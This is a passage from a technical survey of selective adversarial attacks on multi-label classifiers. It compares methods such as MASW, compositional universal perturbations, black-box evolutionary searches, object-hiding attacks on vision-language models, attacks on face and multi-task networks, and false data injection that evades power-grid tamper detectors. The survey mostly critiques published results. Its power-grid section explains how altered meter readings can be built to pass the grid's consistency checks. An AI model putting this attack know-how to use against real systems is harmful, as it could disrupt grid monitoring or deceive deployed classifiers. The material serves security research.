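In a journal paper accepted in May 2024, Su and colleagues argue that earlier attacks on ranked lists define failure too crudely. TkML-AP counts an attack as failed only if the list contains all the correct labels or consists entirely of them. If the correct labels are 2, 3 and 4, an attack that produces the list 1, 2, 3 counts as a full success, just like one that produces 4, 5, 6, although the first leaves two correct labels and the second leaves one.

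They replace this with a graded measure based on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. Su and colleagues divide by the size of the smaller set instead, because they found that the usual version hurt the attack and made the scores depend heavily on k. With this change, the two lists above have failure degrees of 2/3 and 1/3. A second measure is the share of correct labels that still score at least 0.5.

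To minimise both, the attack places two constraints on every correct label: the label must leave the list, and its score must fall below 0.5. Each constraint has a slack variable ζ, the amount by which the label violates it. The attack minimises a weighted sum of the squared slacks while limiting the size of the perturbation.

The weights help when the constraints can't all be met at once. In one photograph, an attack with equal weights left "person" at 0.62, "motorbike" at 0.55 and "boat" at 0.38, so only "boat" fell below 0.5. Reducing the weight on "person", the hardest label to remove, to 0.1 let its score rise to 0.87 but brought "motorbike" down to 0.39, so the attack removed two labels instead of one.

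The "self-paced" method makes this adjustment automatically. After each step, it sets a constraint's weight to

w = c / max(ζ, c),

where c is a cutoff that starts at 0.01. Constraints with slack up to c keep a weight of 1. With c at 0.01, a slack of 0.12 gets a weight of only 0.083. Since the pull of a squared slack is proportional to wζ, every constraint beyond the cutoff pulls with the same strength, c, however badly the attack violates it. The cutoff rises by 1% whenever the objective improves, which brings the harder constraints back in, and otherwise falls back to the average of its previous two values.

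The table compares this attack, MASW, with TkML-AP.

| Test | Success: TkML-AP | Success: MASW | Correct labels below 0.5: TkML-AP | Correct labels below 0.5: MASW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, untargeted, list of 10 | 87.9% | 91.4% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| VOC, lowest-scoring targets, list of 3 | 56.8% | 60.6% | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| NUS-WIDE, untargeted, list of 3 | 96.3% | 98.2% | 79.8% | 98.8% |
| OpenImages, untargeted, list of 3 | 97.3% | 99.9% | 85.3% | 98.5% |

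The gains in success are modest, and with 1,000 test images per dataset, a difference of one or two points is close to sampling error. The gains in the last column are much larger on NUS-WIDE and OpenImages, probably because MASW explicitly pushes correct labels below 0.5 and TkML-AP doesn't. TkMIA's success rates in these tests were slightly below MASW's, but the tests rewarded removing all the correct labels, which TkMIA isn't designed to do.

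(The success rates don't fit the crude definition that Su and colleagues give for them. Under that definition, the graded success rate could never exceed the ordinary one, yet it does in most of their results. The figures fit better if an attack counts as successful only when it achieves its aim completely.)

Giving up on difficult constraints could help a selective attack preserve non-target labels, since letting one change may keep several others intact. The attack shouldn't give up on target labels, though, because the hardest one to remove may be the one the attacker cares about. The main experiments don't show how well the method preserves labels, as they measure only failure to remove or insert them. The supplement defines an attack cost, the share of irrelevant labels whose predictions flip, and adds constraints to limit it.

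### Three meanings of "preserved"

These attacks differ in what they preserve. Suppose a photograph's correct labels are "vehicle", "car", "motorcycle" and "person", in order of score, and the attacker wants to remove "vehicle". When accuracy is measured, the system returns three labels.

| What the attack preserves | Labels after the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same labels | car, motorcycle, person | No non-target label flips, but the output contradicts itself |
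| A consistent label set | person | No contradiction, but two more labels are gone |
| Accuracy scores | car, motorcycle, person | Precision at 3 stays at 100%, but the output contradicts itself |

What the attack needs to preserve depends on who or what uses the output. A spammer may need a picture to keep its "scenery" label. The predicted labels need to be consistent if the defender checks them against a graph or other domain rules. Stable accuracy scores help against an operator who monitors overall performance on images with known labels.

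The choice also affects the reported side effects. Mahmood and Elhamifar calculate the NTR only over labels outside Ψ, so removing "car" and "motorcycle" along with "vehicle" does not increase it. If every label except "vehicle" counted as non-target, the same attack on a 20-label model would have an NTR of 2/19, or about 10.5%.

Sometimes the attacker can satisfy more than one meaning. Removing "car" from this photograph leaves "vehicle" and "motorcycle" in place, so the same-label and consistent outputs are identical, and "person" can take the free position on the list. Removing "vehicle" doesn't allow the attacker to satisfy both meanings. An attacker could pass all of Ψ to TkMIA as the labels to hide, but only "person" would then remain correct, so precision at 3 could be at most 33%. To keep it at 100%, the attack would have to leave "car" and "motorcycle" on the list, which would contradict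 the removal of "vehicle".

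## Attacks that carry over to other images and other models

The attacks described so far use the target model's gradients to compute a new perturbation for every image. An attacker may not have time to do this, or may not have access to the gradients. A universal perturbation saves time because it is one fixed pattern, computed in advance, that the attacker can add to any image. According to *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), the only technical difference from a standard perturbation is that the same vector is applied to all inputs.

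Selective universal perturbations first appeared for models that assign one class per image. *CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) describes a single pattern trained to make a classifier misjudge images from a chosen group of classes, with limited effect on images from other classes. For example, the pattern might cause errors on photographs of cats while leaving most predictions for photographs of dogs unchanged. In multi-label classification, a cat and a dog can appear in the same photograph, so the pattern has to remove one label and leave the other.

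Mahmood and Elhamifar know of only one earlier universal attack on multi-label models, a version of TkML-AP. For each image in turn, Hu and colleagues find the extra perturbation that makes the ranked-list attack succeed, add it to the running total, and project the total back into the budget. The attack is untargeted and has no term to protect other labels.

### Too many target sets

In the direct attack described earlier, Mahmood and Elhamifar optimise one universal perturbation for one target set. They average the target loss and the tanh penalty over training images that contain all the target labels, so they train the perturbation to remove labels, not add them.

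This direct attack needs a separate optimisation for each target set. Each of the |C| labels is either a target or not, so there are 2^|C| possible sets. The 25 labels in the NUS-WIDE experiments allow over 33.5 million sets, of which 53,130 contain exactly five labels.

Mahmood and Elhamifar report in their supplement that one training iteration for 40 target sets took about 18 hours on a single graphics processor. At that rate, one iteration covering every five-label set would take 2.7 years. Storing a perturbation for all 33.5 million possible target sets, at 448 × 448 pixels and four bytes per value, would take about 80 terabytes.

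### Why separately trained perturbations don't add up

Training one perturbation per label and adding together those for the chosen targets works badly, partly because the sum has to fit in the same budget as a single perturbation. The advantage of this shortcut is that 25 labels require only 25 perturbations.

Suppose we add two perturbations that each change every pixel value by either +ε or −ε, in unrelated patterns. They agree on about half of the values, where clipping reduces their sum from ±2ε to ±ε, and cancel on the other half. In a linear model, each perturbation therefore keeps only half of its effect on its own label. Each keeps 37.5% of its effect when five are combined, and about 18% when 20 are combined. A perturbation that is barely strong enough to remove its label on its own will fail when combined with others.

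Changing the weights in the sum doesn't solve the problem. Mahmood and Elhamifar tested a version that learns the best weights for each target set, and with five targets on OpenImages it succeeded on 13.4% of images. They conclude that no combination of the separately trained perturbations reaches the region where all the target labels disappear, so the perturbations themselves have to change.

### Training each perturbation to work with the others

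Their compositional attack also adds one perturbation per label, but it trains each one in the presence of the others. For each label k, a training step works like this:

1. Mix some of the other labels' perturbations into label k's perturbation, and project the sum into the budget.
2. Measure whether the mixture removes label k from the training images.
3. Measure how many labels it flips among those whose perturbations are not in the mixture.
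4. Adjust label k's perturbation to improve both results.

Label k's perturbation is thus trained to keep working whatever other perturbations the attacker might add to it. The third step makes the attack selective, since the label "person" should change only if the attacker has included its perturbation.

Mahmood and Elhamifar explain the method with a picture of intersecting cones. In it, u₁ is the perturbation that removes "car" and u₂ is the one that removes "person". The cone for "car" starts at u₁ and extends in the directions of all the other perturbations. In training, the attacker aims to make every point in this cone remove "car". Likewise, the cone for "person" starts at u₂, and every point in it should remove "person". The sum u₁ + u₂ lies in both cones, because it can be reached from u₁ by moving along u₂ or from u₂ by moving along u₁. It should therefore remove both labels,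 even if the attacker never trained on that pair.

To check this, they combined the two perturbations in different amounts and averaged the models' confidence in the target labels over all pairs of labels. The resulting map had a prominent region where both labels disappeared when the perturbations were trained jointly, but not when they were trained separately. The cone description is only approximate, because training uses weights between 0 and 1, which cover a bounded part of each cone, and clipping to the budget changes the perturbations' directions.

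The formulation also requires the perturbations to be at right angles to each other, but this alone doesn't protect the kept label. In the two-label example, the target-only perturbation (−1, 0) is at right angles to (0, −1) but still lowers the kept label's logit. The penalty in the third step protects that label. The published algorithm has no step that enforces right angles, and it may not need one. An image of this size has about 600,000 values, and two random vectors with that many values are typically almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.001.

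There are two versions of the method, which differ in how they choose the mixture:

- CMLUα looks for the worst case. It takes ten optimisation steps to find the set of other perturbations that most damages the result, then trains against that set.
- CMLUβ picks the other perturbations at random and gives each a random weight between 0 and 1.

CMLUα takes longer to train than CMLUβ because of the search. According to the supplement, each training iteration on NUS-WIDE takes about 28 hours for CMLUα and 11 for CMLUβ. The 11 hours are no more than it takes to train the 25 single-label perturbations separately.

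### Results with up to 20 targets

The largest test uses 100 labels from OpenImages, a budget of ε = 0.05, and an ASL classifier, which is trained with a loss that gives less weight to easily rejected labels. It covers 100 target sets of each size that Mahmood and Elhamifar list. For sets of five labels, there are about 75 million possibilities.

| Attack | Success: 1 target | Success: 5 | Success: 20 | NTR: 1 target | NTR: 5 | NTR: 20 |
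|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, trained for the exact set | 97.6% | 95.7% | 96.8% | 0.64% | 0.96% | 1.47% |
| CMLUβ | 97.3% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 0.72% | 0.98% | 1.67% |
| CMLUα | 92.2% | 39.4% | 32.3% | 0.72% | 0.83% | 0.77% |
| NAG | 95.9% | 89.7% | 84.2% | 0.81% | 1.07% | 1.84% |
| Sum of separately trained perturbations | 97.6% | 0.42% | 0% | 0.64% | 0.20% | – |

CMLUβ almost matches perturbations trained for each exact set of targets, in both success and side effects. Adding separately trained perturbations together fails on more than 99% of images when there are five targets. The low NTR of 0.20% for this method was measured only on the few images where it succeeded, so it doesn't show that the method is selective.

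Surprisingly, the worst-case version does much worse than the random one. Mahmood and Elhamifar don't explain why, but perhaps the worst mixture of up to 99 other perturbations is so disruptive that training against it helps little with ordinary mixtures.

NAG is a generative network that the paper adapted to produce perturbations for a requested set of labels. The paper argues that NAG affects many other labels because it learns to attack groups of labels together. The OpenImages results support this only weakly, since NAG's NTR with five targets is less than 0.1 percentage points above CMLUβ's. The gap is larger on MS-COCO with one target, where NAG's NTR is 10.1% and CMLUβ's is 8.9%.

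The side effects look more serious on the smaller datasets. With one target and the ASL classifier, CMLUβ's NTR is 7.96% on NUS-WIDE and 8.90% on MS-COCO. If these rates cover only the 25 and 40 labels selected for the experiments, a successful attack on one label also flips about two others on NUS-WIDE and three or four on MS-COCO. The direct attack is only somewhat better, flipping about 1.5 and 2.5 other labels respectively. Composing the perturbations therefore adds some side effects, but most come from using one fixed pattern on every image.

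The patterns are also noticeable. The structural similarity between the original and perturbed NUS-WIDE images averaged 0.66 for one attack and 0.67 for the other. Identical images score 1, so these values are low for a change that is meant to be imperceptible.

Mahmood and Elhamifar acknowledge that correlated labels such as "cat" and "animal" remain a limitation of the method. An attacker who can see an image's labels could partly avoid this problem by finding the consistent target set and adding the stored perturbations for every label in it. This would require a small library of perturbations instead of one, but almost no extra computation and no new optimisation.

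### Transfer from one classifier to another

An attacker can apply a universal perturbation to a new image without computing gradients for it, but still needs a model to train the perturbation on. If the perturbation also works on other models, the attacker can train it on a substitute for the target model. Mahmood and Elhamifar tested this with two classifiers, ASL and ML-Decoder, which uses attention to gather evidence for each label from different parts of the image. The table shows the results for CMLUβ.

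| Trained on → tested on | Dataset | Success: 1 target | Success: 3 | Success: 5 | NTR: 1 target | NTR: 3 | NTR: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL → ML-Decoder | NUS-WIDE | 89.9% | 78.4% | 75.4% | 4.21% | 3.80% | 3.29% |
| ML-Decoder → ASL | NUS-WIDE | 33.5% | 0.16% | 0% | 6.02% | 0.85% | – |
| ASL → ML-Decoder | MS-COCO | 42.9% | 17.6% | 6.4% | 7.39% | 8.39% | 9.04% |
| ML-Decoder → ASL | MS-COCO | 64.8% | 34.5% | 21.2% | 10.6% | 10.9% | 13.3% |

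How well a perturbation transfers between two models depends heavily on which one it was trained on, and the better choice changes with the dataset. On NUS-WIDE, perturbations trained on ASL work well against ML-Decoder, but those trained on ML-Decoder almost never remove three labels from ASL. On MS-COCO, perturbations trained on ML-Decoder transfer better. An attacker without access to the target model can't tell in advance which substitute model will work better.

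Success also falls as the number of targets grows, since an attempt fails if the new model still predicts even one target label. Perturbations trained for the exact target set have the same weakness. They transferred slightly better than CMLUβ from ASL to ML-Decoder on NUS-WIDE, but worse in both directions on MS-COCO. Mahmood and Elhamifar infer that the two models often share adversarial regions for different labels. The first row of the table supports this inference much better than the second.

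The main paper reports only success rates for these tests, and the NTR figures come from its supplement. Comparing these figures with the NTR of perturbations trained on the tested model itself helps show whether selectivity transfers. On NUS-WIDE, perturbations trained on ML-Decoder have an NTR of 4.23% with one target and 3.02% with five, close to the 4.21% and 3.29% in the table for transferred perturbations. Selectivity therefore transfers about as well as the attack does for this pair of models. It transfers less well from ML-Decoder to ASL on MS-COCO, where the NTR with five targets is 13.3%, compared with 9.59% for perturbations trained on ASL.

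These rates exclude failed attempts, which made up 79% to 94% of all attempts with five targets on MS-COCO. Mahmood and Elhamifar also observe that the more transferable of the two attacks has the higher NTR, which holds in nine of the eleven comparisons their tables allow. This pattern suggests that some of the extra success comes from perturbations that disturb the second model more broadly.

### Searching without gradients

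An attacker who can query the target model can also search for a perturbation directly. Evolutionary methods are commonly used because they require only a score for each candidate. In differential evolution, the attacker keeps a population of candidate perturbations. To make a new candidate, the attacker takes the difference between two existing ones, scales it and adds it to a third, usually keeping some values from a fourth. The new candidate replaces the fourth if it scores better.

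Kong, Luo and colleagues used this approach in *Evolutionary Multilabel Adversarial Examples* (2023), with new rules for scoring and combining the candidates. Differential evolution doesn't protect the non-target labels by itself, so the attacker has to build that protection into the score, for example by subtracting a penalty for each non-target label that flips. This is easy because the score doesn't need a gradient and can count flips directly. The search is difficult because the perturbation has so many values and every new candidate requires a query.

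The search becomes harder if the model returns only its final labels. *Multilabel Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Only With Predicted Labels* (Kong, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents two attacks for this setting. ML-BA adapts the boundary attack, which starts from an image that already produces the desired output and moves it towards the original while keeping that output. ML-LBA uses differential evolution. Both hid a single label, but ML-LBA needed fewer queries and much smaller perturbations.

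Hiding a label is a looser goal than a selective attack, because the other labels may change. An attacker could make the boundary attack selective by accepting a step only if every non-target label also stays the same. Each query returns all the labels, so this check needs no extra queries. However, the starting image would also need exactly the right labels. To remove "car" from a photograph labeled "car", "person" and "road", the attacker would need a different image that the model labels only "person" and "road". Such an image may be hard to find if the combination is unusual.

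Other label-only attacks try to change as many labels as possible. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) describes an attack on text classifiers that uses only predicted labels and 50 example texts. In the multi-label case, it tries to minimise the overlap between the labels before and after the attack. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive transplanting of black-box adversarial attacks from multi-class to multi-label models*, adapt a wider range of black-box methods. Such adaptations are selective only if the attacker changes the objective as well as the output format, because the original multi-class attacks had no other labels to preserve.

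### Training a proxy model

*Multi-Label Black-box Attacks via Evolutionary Structured Many-objective Adversarial Perturbations*, an undated manuscript, uses a proxy model to attack classifiers of tabular data. Its method, ML-MAP, evolves a small proxy classifier and a perturbation together, so that each adapts to the other. ML-MAP adds the same perturbation vector to a compressed representation of every record, then converts the result back. The perturbation is therefore universal in the compressed space, but the resulting change to the data differs from record to record.

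ML-MAP balances four goals: a successful attack, an accurate proxy, altered records that resemble the originals, and a small perturbation. None of them protects non-target labels. The micro-F1 score combines precision and recall over all labels, and an attack succeeds if it lowers this score, no matter which labels cause the drop.

The side effects vary widely as a result. On enron, a dataset with 53 labels, the attack raised the average number of wrong labels per record from about 3 to 45 for the model PACA, but only from 3.0 to 3.3 for the model CLIF. Even the CLIF result isn't selective, because the attacker didn't choose which labels changed. On genbase, a dataset with 27 labels, the attack reduced the micro-F1 scores of two models to zero with only about 1.3 wrong labels per record. Records in genbase have 1.25 labels on average, so the attack had probably removed every correct label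 and added almost no incorrect ones.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and answers in text. It can serve as a multi-label classifier if a user asks it to list what a picture contains or to check each label in turn. Recent attacks on these models have tried to change one item and keep the rest, though the tests below measure captions and answers to questions, not sets of labels.

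*Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a selective attack through a proxy model. The proxy includes a Q-Former, a component that condenses an image into 32 vectors as input to a language model. The attack pushes these vectors towards a false answer, such as the wrong colour for a pedestrian's coat. A preservation term exempts the three vectors most similar to the false answer and penalises squared changes in the other 29, so it constrains the other answers only indirectly, through the features behind them.

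The test used 1,065 images, each with a target question and an unrelated question about a different region. All five models had answered both questions correctly before the attack. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Model | False answer given: without term | False answer given: with term | Unrelated answer correct: without term | Unrelated answer correct: with term |
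|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 83.0% | 83.3% | 80.6% | 85.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 83.2% | 85.8% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 66.6% | 66.9% | 70.8% | 74.2% |
| LLaVA | 66.3% | 65.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 53.9% | 52.4% | 82.3% | 83.4% |

On the first three models, which have their own Q-Former, the term preserves 3 to 6 points more of the unrelated answers without reducing the attack's success. LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT use a simpler component instead of a Q-Former, and on them the term preserves only 1 to 2 points more and lowers the attack's success by about 1 point. Preservation seems to transfer best when the proxy and the target process images in similar ways.

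Even with the term, 14% to 26% of the unrelated answers changed from right to wrong. The test checks only one such answer per image, while a tagger would return dozens of labels. If each answer on BLIP-2 had an independent 15% chance of failing, at least one of ten answers would fail on 80% of images. The attack also had a large advantage for a black-box method, because the proxy used the same vision encoder as the model under attack. Cao and colleagues report that their method also transfers to commercial Gemini and GPT models, where an attacker couldn't match the encoder.

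With full access to the model, an attacker can target one object more precisely. *VIP* (2025) hides an object by suppressing the model's attention to the region that contains it. It measures preservation by how similar the caption stays, but only on images where the object has disappeared. Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, argue that suppression leaves a gap in the model's representation, which the language model fills with invented objects. For example, after *VIP* hid a person on a park bench, the caption mentioned a fire hydrant that wasn't there. In a multi-label classifier, the equivalent error would be a non-target label flipping from absent to present.

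Their own method makes the features of the object's region resemble those of the background. It matches the average and spread of the region's features to those of background features, pulls each feature towards a weighted average of background features, and penalises changes outside the region. On MS-COCO images with LLaVA, it hid the object in 95% of cases, and the new captions kept 82% of the objects mentioned in the original ones. *VIP* hid the object in 88% of cases, and its captions kept 48% of the objects.

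The preservation figures should be read with caution. The formula counts the hidden object among those to keep, so a perfect attack on a caption with five objects would score only 80%. The reported preservation rate and rate of invented objects also add up to exactly 100% in 23 of 24 cases, although their formulas don't imply this, so at least one of them may not have been calculated as described. The perturbation budget was also large, at ε = 0.2, which is 51 of 255 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

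A caption is also a poor substitute for a set of tags, because it mentions only some of what the model recognises. An object can drop out of the caption even though the model would still answer "yes" if asked whether it is present. To measure an NTR, a tester would have to ask about every label before and after the attack and count the answers that changed.

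## Selective attacks on face analysis, power grids and other systems

In the attacks described so far, one model usually produces all the labels, but several models may also process the same input. A website might use one model to estimate the age of the person in a profile photograph and another to estimate gender. A car might use one camera image to segment the scene and estimate depth. An attacker may want to disrupt one of these models or tasks and leave the rest working.

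Separate models don't share layers, but they take the same pixels as input, so a perturbation can still affect them all. To keep a model's output unchanged, the attacker needs that model's gradients. If one output is a category and another is a distance, their losses have different units, so the attacker has to decide how to weight them. The attacker also may not know about every model that uses the input.

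### Four classifiers and one photograph

In *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021), Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues suggest using selective attacks to protect privacy. A person could alter a profile photograph so that a model fails to infer their sexual orientation while smile detection still works. The final version of the study, *Attack Some while Protecting Others* (2023), opens with an example of an attacker who wants an age model to predict "young" while an attractiveness model still predicts "pretty".

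The study trains a separate network on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, for each of four concepts: gender, glasses, age (under 30, or 30 and over) and "pretty". The attacker has white-box access to all four networks. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on 993 images under L∞ attacks. The ordinary attack is PGD against the gender classifier alone.

| Attack | Gender | Glasses | Age | Pretty |
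|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 98.7% | 85.7% | 81.8% |
| Gender, ordinary attack | 0% | 50.5% | 40.8% | 35.7% |
| Gender, protecting the other three | 0% | 96.7% | 89.5% | 71.2% |
| Gender, glasses and age, protecting "pretty" | 9.7% | 13.4% | 15.7% | 95.3% |

The test images are split evenly between the classes, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The ordinary attack on gender lowers the glasses classifier's accuracy to 50%, although separate networks classify gender and glasses. All four classifiers started from the same pretrained network, which may have left them with similar features. The side effects are milder under the L2 norm, where the same kind of attack lowers accuracy to 88.4% for glasses and 64.1% for age.

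No test in the tables attacks age alone while protecting "pretty". The attack works well in the last row, which comes closest to that test. Averaging separate PGD attacks on the same three classifiers left glasses at 77.4%. Similarly, separately trained universal perturbations lose their effect when added together.

### How the attack protects a classifier

The attacker can solve the problem exactly when the classifiers are linear. The constraints are the same as in Song and colleagues' attack, with one inequality per classifier, but they are exact because a linear model's gradients are constant. The attacker can also give each input value its own weight, to avoid changing some of them. A linear program then finds the smallest weighted perturbation under the L1 or L∞ norm.

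Belavadi and colleagues tested selective attacks on handwritten digits, with classifiers for "even", "5 or more" and "zero". An L1 attack on "5 or more" and "zero" reduced the recall of both to 0, so neither classifier found any of its true cases. The accuracy of "even" rose slightly.

For neural networks, the attack maximises

(1/M) · Σ L(fᵢ(x + r), yᵢ) + (1/N) · Σ L(fⱼ(x + r), ȳⱼ),

where the first sum covers the M attacked classifiers and the second covers the N protected ones. yᵢ is the true label and ȳⱼ is the opposite of the true label. The second sum therefore pushes each protected classifier away from the wrong answer, whereas MLA-C pulls it towards the right one.

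The two behave very differently if L is cross-entropy, even though they sound equivalent for a binary classifier. MLA-C's push on a present label weakens as confidence in the label rises, but here the push has strength σ(z), which grows. At a logit of 3, the push is 0.95 here and 0.05 in MLA-C, and at −3 these values are swapped. The attack therefore pushes hardest on labels that are already safe and barely pushes back those it has already flipped.

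In the two-label example from earlier sections, this attack would fail if attack and protection had equal weights. The target pulls with a strength of 0.27 and the kept label with 0.62, so the first step raises the target's logit by about 0.41 per unit length. Later steps increase the imbalance. With weights of 0.8 on attack and 0.2 on protection, the first step would lower the target's logit by about 1.63 per unit length.

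Belavadi and colleagues fix the weights in advance. They describe a way to search for a direction that improves every objective, but leave it out for simplicity and speed. To test how much the weights matter, they attack gender while protecting age and ethnicity on UTKFace, another face photo dataset, under the L2 norm.

| Weights (attack, protection) | Gender | Age | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
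| No attack | 99.0% | 97.2% | 100% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 57.6% | 96.1% | 98.3% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 36.1% | 94.1% | 95.9% |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 35.6% | 92.7% | 91.2% |

Raising the attack weight from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers gender accuracy by more than 21 points and the accuracy of each protected classifier by about 2. Raising it again to 0.8 barely lowers gender accuracy further, but lowers ethnicity accuracy by nearly 5 more points. An attacker could find the useful range with a few trials.

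### Protected accuracy and preserved answers

This study measures protection by accuracy, so a label can count as protected even when the attack changes the classifier's answer. When the attack protects "pretty" in the CelebA test, accuracy rises from 81.8% to 95.3%, so the answer must have changed on at least 13.5% of the images. Counting flips from the clean output, as van Thiel does, would classify all of those changes as side effects. The attacker must also know the true labels, which is a reasonable assumption for people altering their own photographs but less so for someone altering a stranger's.

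Each accuracy figure also covers only one classifier. A selective attack needs every attacked classifier to fail and every protected one to stay correct on the same image, and the results don't include how many images meet this condition.

Protecting more classifiers can weaken the protection of each. In an L∞ attack on the gender classifier using UTKFace, the age classifier keeps 80.9% accuracy if it is the only one protected. If the attacker also protects the ethnicity classifier, age accuracy drops to 61.4%, not far above chance. Belavadi and colleagues see no fixed upper limit on the number of protected classifiers, but they had only four classifiers in total.

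They go too far in arguing that protection becomes impossible when the protected classifier relies on every feature the attacker must change. The two-label example meets this condition, because the target depends only on the first input value and the kept label depends on both. Yet the step (−0.5, 0.0625) removes the target and preserves the kept label, because a small increase in the second value makes up for the loss from the first. The attacker needs the two labels' gradients to differ in direction, which is possible even when the labels share features.

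### One task in a shared network

A multi-task network has a common body, called the backbone, and a separate output layer or "head" for each task. The method of Guo and colleagues, described earlier, attacks one task of such a network and adjusts the protection of the others after every step. The attacked task has a positive weight and each protected task a negative one. The automatic version updates the weight of protected task i by

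wᵢ ← wᵢ − λᵢ · (Lᵢ(x + r) − Lᵢ(x)).

A rise in the task's loss makes the weight more negative. Whenever the loss is at or below its clean value, the method multiplies the step size λᵢ by a factor α between 0 and 1. This dampens oscillations, but λᵢ never increases again. With α at 0.5, ten such steps would cut λᵢ to about a thousandth of its original value, and the weight would hardly change if the loss rose again.

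The attacker can also tune the weights by hand, starting small and increasing the weight of any task that gets worse. The two approaches gave similar results. The next table shows results for the automatic version on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Segmentation is scored by mIoU, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, so higher is better. Disparity, which a system can use to calculate depth, is scored by error, so lower is better.

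| Attacked task | Segmentation | Part segmentation | Disparity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 51.8 | 81.5 |
| Segmentation, others unprotected | 20.5 | 35.0 | 119.7 |
| Segmentation, others protected | 17.1 | 52.8 | 81.2 |
| Disparity, others unprotected | 25.8 | 26.7 | 490 |
| Disparity, others protected | 56.4 | 52.0 | 644 |

The protected tasks perform slightly better than they do without any attack. More surprisingly, the attacks that protect them also damage their targets more than the unprotected attacks do. Removing a constraint can't lower the maximum loss an attacker could reach, so the unprotected attacks probably fell short of that maximum, or their higher loss didn't produce worse scores. In either case, the table doesn't show that an attacker can protect tasks without weakening the attack.

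Preserving a task is also easier than preserving a set of labels, because the attack has to keep only two losses low, each averaged over a whole image. As with GMLA's summed loss, one part of the output can get worse if another gets better. For example, a pedestrian could disappear from the protected segmentation map while the road improves, and the average loss would stay low.

Leaving the other tasks intact can make an attack easier to detect. If segmentation misses a car that object detection still finds, the two outputs disagree. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes checking for such disagreements before a vehicle uses the outputs. An attack that damages every task may be harder to detect this way, but it is no longer selective. For example, *UniAda* (2026), an attack on driving systems, adapts its weights to cause errors in several controls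 at once without protecting any of them.

Guo and colleagues and Belavadi and colleagues also attacked models hardened by adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. On Cityscapes, the protected attack lowered the segmentation score to 31.2 with hardening, compared with 17.1 without it, again without harming the other tasks. However, Guo and colleagues report identical clean scores for the hardened and ordinary networks, which is unlikely because adversarial training usually changes them. They may therefore have compared the preserved scores with the wrong baseline. Belavadi and colleagues found that hardened classifiers were more resistant to both attack and protection, but their hardened glasses classifier got only 50.35% of the clean test images right, so its results are weak evidence.

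### Attacking a task without seeing it

An attacker may want to disable a task whose output is secret. Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning*, imagine a face-recognition gate that openly identifies visitors and secretly estimates their age and gender. The attacker has the backbone and can use the visible heads, but has no access to the hidden heads or to labelled data for their tasks. Access to the backbone is realistic if the developer used an unmodified public pretrained network.

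The attack exploits catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose one skill while training on others:

1. The attacker copies the backbone B and trains the copy on the visible tasks only. The result, B′, still supports those tasks but has lost some of what the hidden task needs.
2. For a given image x, the attacker computes the features B′(x).
3. The attacker then searches for a perturbation r that makes the original backbone produce similar features, by minimising ‖B(x + r) − B′(x)‖.

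A penalty keeps the altered features useful for the visible tasks. Zhe and colleagues tested the attack on CelebA and DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs. They report that it degraded the hidden task at least 20% more than earlier attacks that need no access to that task, and had only a limited effect on the visible tasks.

The attacker can't single out one hidden task, because forgetting can affect anything the visible tasks don't need. With two hidden tasks, the model would probably get worse at both. If a hidden task depends on the same features as a visible one, training on the visible task may preserve it, and the attack would have little effect.

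### Hiding false measurements in a power grid

A power grid's control centre estimates the state of the grid from meter readings. In a false data injection attack, someone alters the readings to distort the estimate. *LESSON* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2024) attacks a multi-label detector designed to locate such tampering. Each label corresponds to a location and is present when the detector classifies that location as attacked.

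The attacker also has to get past an older check. It usually relies on the model z = Hx + e, where z holds the readings, x holds the state variables, H relates the states to the readings, and e is the measurement noise. The control centre finds the x that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the readings still differ too much from Hx.

Suppose one meter measures x and another measures 2x. If the true value of x is 3, the readings are 3 and 6. If the attacker changes only the first reading to 3.5, no value of x fits both. The best estimate is 3.1, with errors of 0.4 and −0.2 that may trigger the alarm. If the attacker changes the readings to 3.5 and 7, they fit x = 3.5 perfectly and pass the older check.

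LESSON therefore perturbs the state variables and calculates the readings from them. This changes the readings by Hc, where c is the change in the state, and leaves the errors unchanged. The attacker can change the readings only in combinations that H allows, whereas an image attack can change every pixel independently. A change of variables keeps the perturbation within a physically plausible range, and the attacker can adjust the loss function to the labels wanted from the detector.

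To hide the tampering completely, the attacker must change the labels of the attacked locations to "normal" and keep the other locations at "normal", since a false alarm elsewhere would also attract attention. Every score should therefore end up low, which makes this attack more like hiding all labels than like removing "car" while keeping "road".

Tian and colleagues tested four versions of the attack, which differ in the error they cause in the state estimate and in the detector output they are designed to produce. On a simulated grid with 118 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and consumers connect), all four succeeded every time. On grids with 14 and 30 buses, the hardest version succeeded more than 60% of the time, and most of the others came close to 100%. Larger grids have more state variables to adjust, which may explain the difference.

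Success falls as the original tampering grows, because hiding it takes a larger perturbation and the physical limits leave less room. The results also depend on the optimiser's learning rate. For two of the versions, too high a rate quickly reduces success to zero.

These tests use the DC model of a grid, in which readings depend linearly on the state. Real grids run on alternating current, where the relation is nonlinear, so adding Hc would no longer leave the errors exactly unchanged. Tian and colleagues expect similar weaknesses there but leave testing this to future work.

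### Chest X-rays without protected labels

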